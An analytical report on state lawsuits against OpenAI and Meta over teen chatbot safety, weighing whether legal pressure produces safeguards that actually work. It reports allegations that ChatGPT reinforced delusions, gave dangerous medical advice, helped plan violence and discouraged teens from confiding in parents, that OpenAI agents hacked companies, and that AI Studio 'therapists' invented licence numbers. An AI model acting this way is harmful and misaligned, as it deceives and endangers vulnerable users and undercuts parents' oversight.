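A week after the tests came out, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had shared with it. The complaints cover much more than harm to teenagers, including allegations that OpenAI's agents hacked other companies.

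OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep improving them. All the incidents in the states' lawsuits may date from before August 2026, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), so the states may have little direct evidence about ChatGPT for Teens. Their lawsuits cannot have caused the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, because it launched two months before they sued. Florida's earlier lawsuit and the subpoena could have caused it, but OpenAI had been developing protections for teenagers for more than a year.

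The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law, under which a company can be liable for selling a dangerous product while telling the public it is safe. This makes decoupling a legal risk. If a company announces a safeguard but does little to implement it, prosecutors can compare the announcement with test results.

But a company can close that gap by promising less. After reviewing the institute's draft, OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page. The more accurate description helps parents, but it didn't make alerts arrive any sooner. The states are therefore also asking courts to order changes to ChatGPT itself, as well as financial penalties. They want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

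### Meta and the price of waiting

State lawsuits can involve billions of dollars and take years to resolve. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, claiming it had designed its social media platforms to be addictive to children. About three years later, in August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion and to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. New Mexico won $942 million in penalties and other relief in a separate case.

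These cases were about social media feeds, not chatbots. Meta restricted at least one chatbot product much faster, while the states were still litigating. 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio* reports that accounts with under-18 birthdates could no longer open AI Studio, where users create chatbot characters, though adults still could. On the same day, 404 Media had published an investigation into AI Studio "therapists" that invented licence numbers.

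The timing suggests that journalists, rather than a court, prompted the block. But dozens of states were already suing Meta over harm to children, so its managers had reason to fear how prosecutors would use the next story. Meta and OpenAI both later added rules for teenagers' chatbot use in response to criticism, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

After settling, Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar child-safety measures. OpenAI likewise says it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". These appeals are self-interested, but a company that reforms alone does face a disadvantage. If it makes its chatbot less engaging for teenagers, some of them will move to a rival. A law that covers every company removes much of that disadvantage, unlike a voluntary reform or a settlement with one company.

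### Does legal force make a safeguard work?

Legal pressure can lead a company to withdraw a feature, build a safeguard that works, or announce one that doesn't. Withdrawal is the easiest to check because a reporter can open an account with a 15-year-old's birthdate and see whether the chat loads, as 404 Media did with AI Studio. This test doesn't measure how many minors get in by lying about their age.

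Testing whether a safeguard works takes much more effort, because testers need hundreds of realistic prompts and experts to judge the answers. OpenAI's October 2025 update for users in distress, released after the Raines sued, did work, at least in the company's own tests.

By contrast, OpenAI announced the eating disorder alerts on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September, more than three weeks later. Parents who relied on the announcement in between did not have this protection. Study Hours, which let parents choose when Study Mode comes on, did exist, but a student could leave Study Mode by deleting one word from a message. OpenAI told Fried that it had intended this flexibility, so the safeguard is weak by design.

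Involving public officials didn't prevent these problems. OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the 2025 parental controls while both were deciding whether to oppose its restructuring. They had more leverage than any advisory council, but a year later the alerts still failed in tests. The two officials may have improved the controls in ways that outsiders can't see, but approving a plan for alerts doesn't verify that they arrive.

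A legal duty would be much more useful if it specified a result. For example, a court could order OpenAI to alert a linked parent within an hour of a teenager explicitly disclosing suicidal plans, and to let independent testers check that it does. OpenAI already has a one-hour target, so the order would mostly hold the company to its own standard. But a system tuned to miss fewer crises will also send more false alarms, and some teenagers will stop confiding in a chatbot that reports them. An alert could also endanger a child with an abusive parent.

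Mandatory disclosure might achieve almost as much. King and Lenox could judge the chemical industry's programme only because US law required factories to report their emissions. Chatbot companies don't have to report how often their safeguards fail. OpenAI does publish some under-18 test scores, but the institute found no safety data on individual features that would let a parent or school check the promises made at launch.

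### Lawsuits and outrage arrive together

None of these cases separates the effect of law from the effect of publicity. The Raine family's lawsuit was a legal threat to OpenAI, and it was also how many people first heard that a chatbot had discussed suicide with a teenager. News reports lead to investigations, and lawsuits produce documents that reporters use in later stories. Character.AI might have closed open-ended chat even if its managers had feared only bad headlines, though probably later.

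Legal threats also don't explain everything, because companies respond to the same threat differently. Grieving families sued both OpenAI and Character.AI, but only Character.AI removed the feature at issue. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that the new teen version of ChatGPT "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

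California may soon provide a cleaner comparison. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, a new state law will require companies to turn off certain advertising and data settings for Californian teenagers, who won't be able to turn them back on on their own. ChatGPT currently leaves many of these settings on by default. Teenagers in neighbouring Nevada use the same product, and their parents read the same news, but the law won't cover them. If OpenAI changes the settings only in California, the law will be the obvious cause. If it changes them everywhere, the reason could be public pressure, or that one version is cheaper to run than two.
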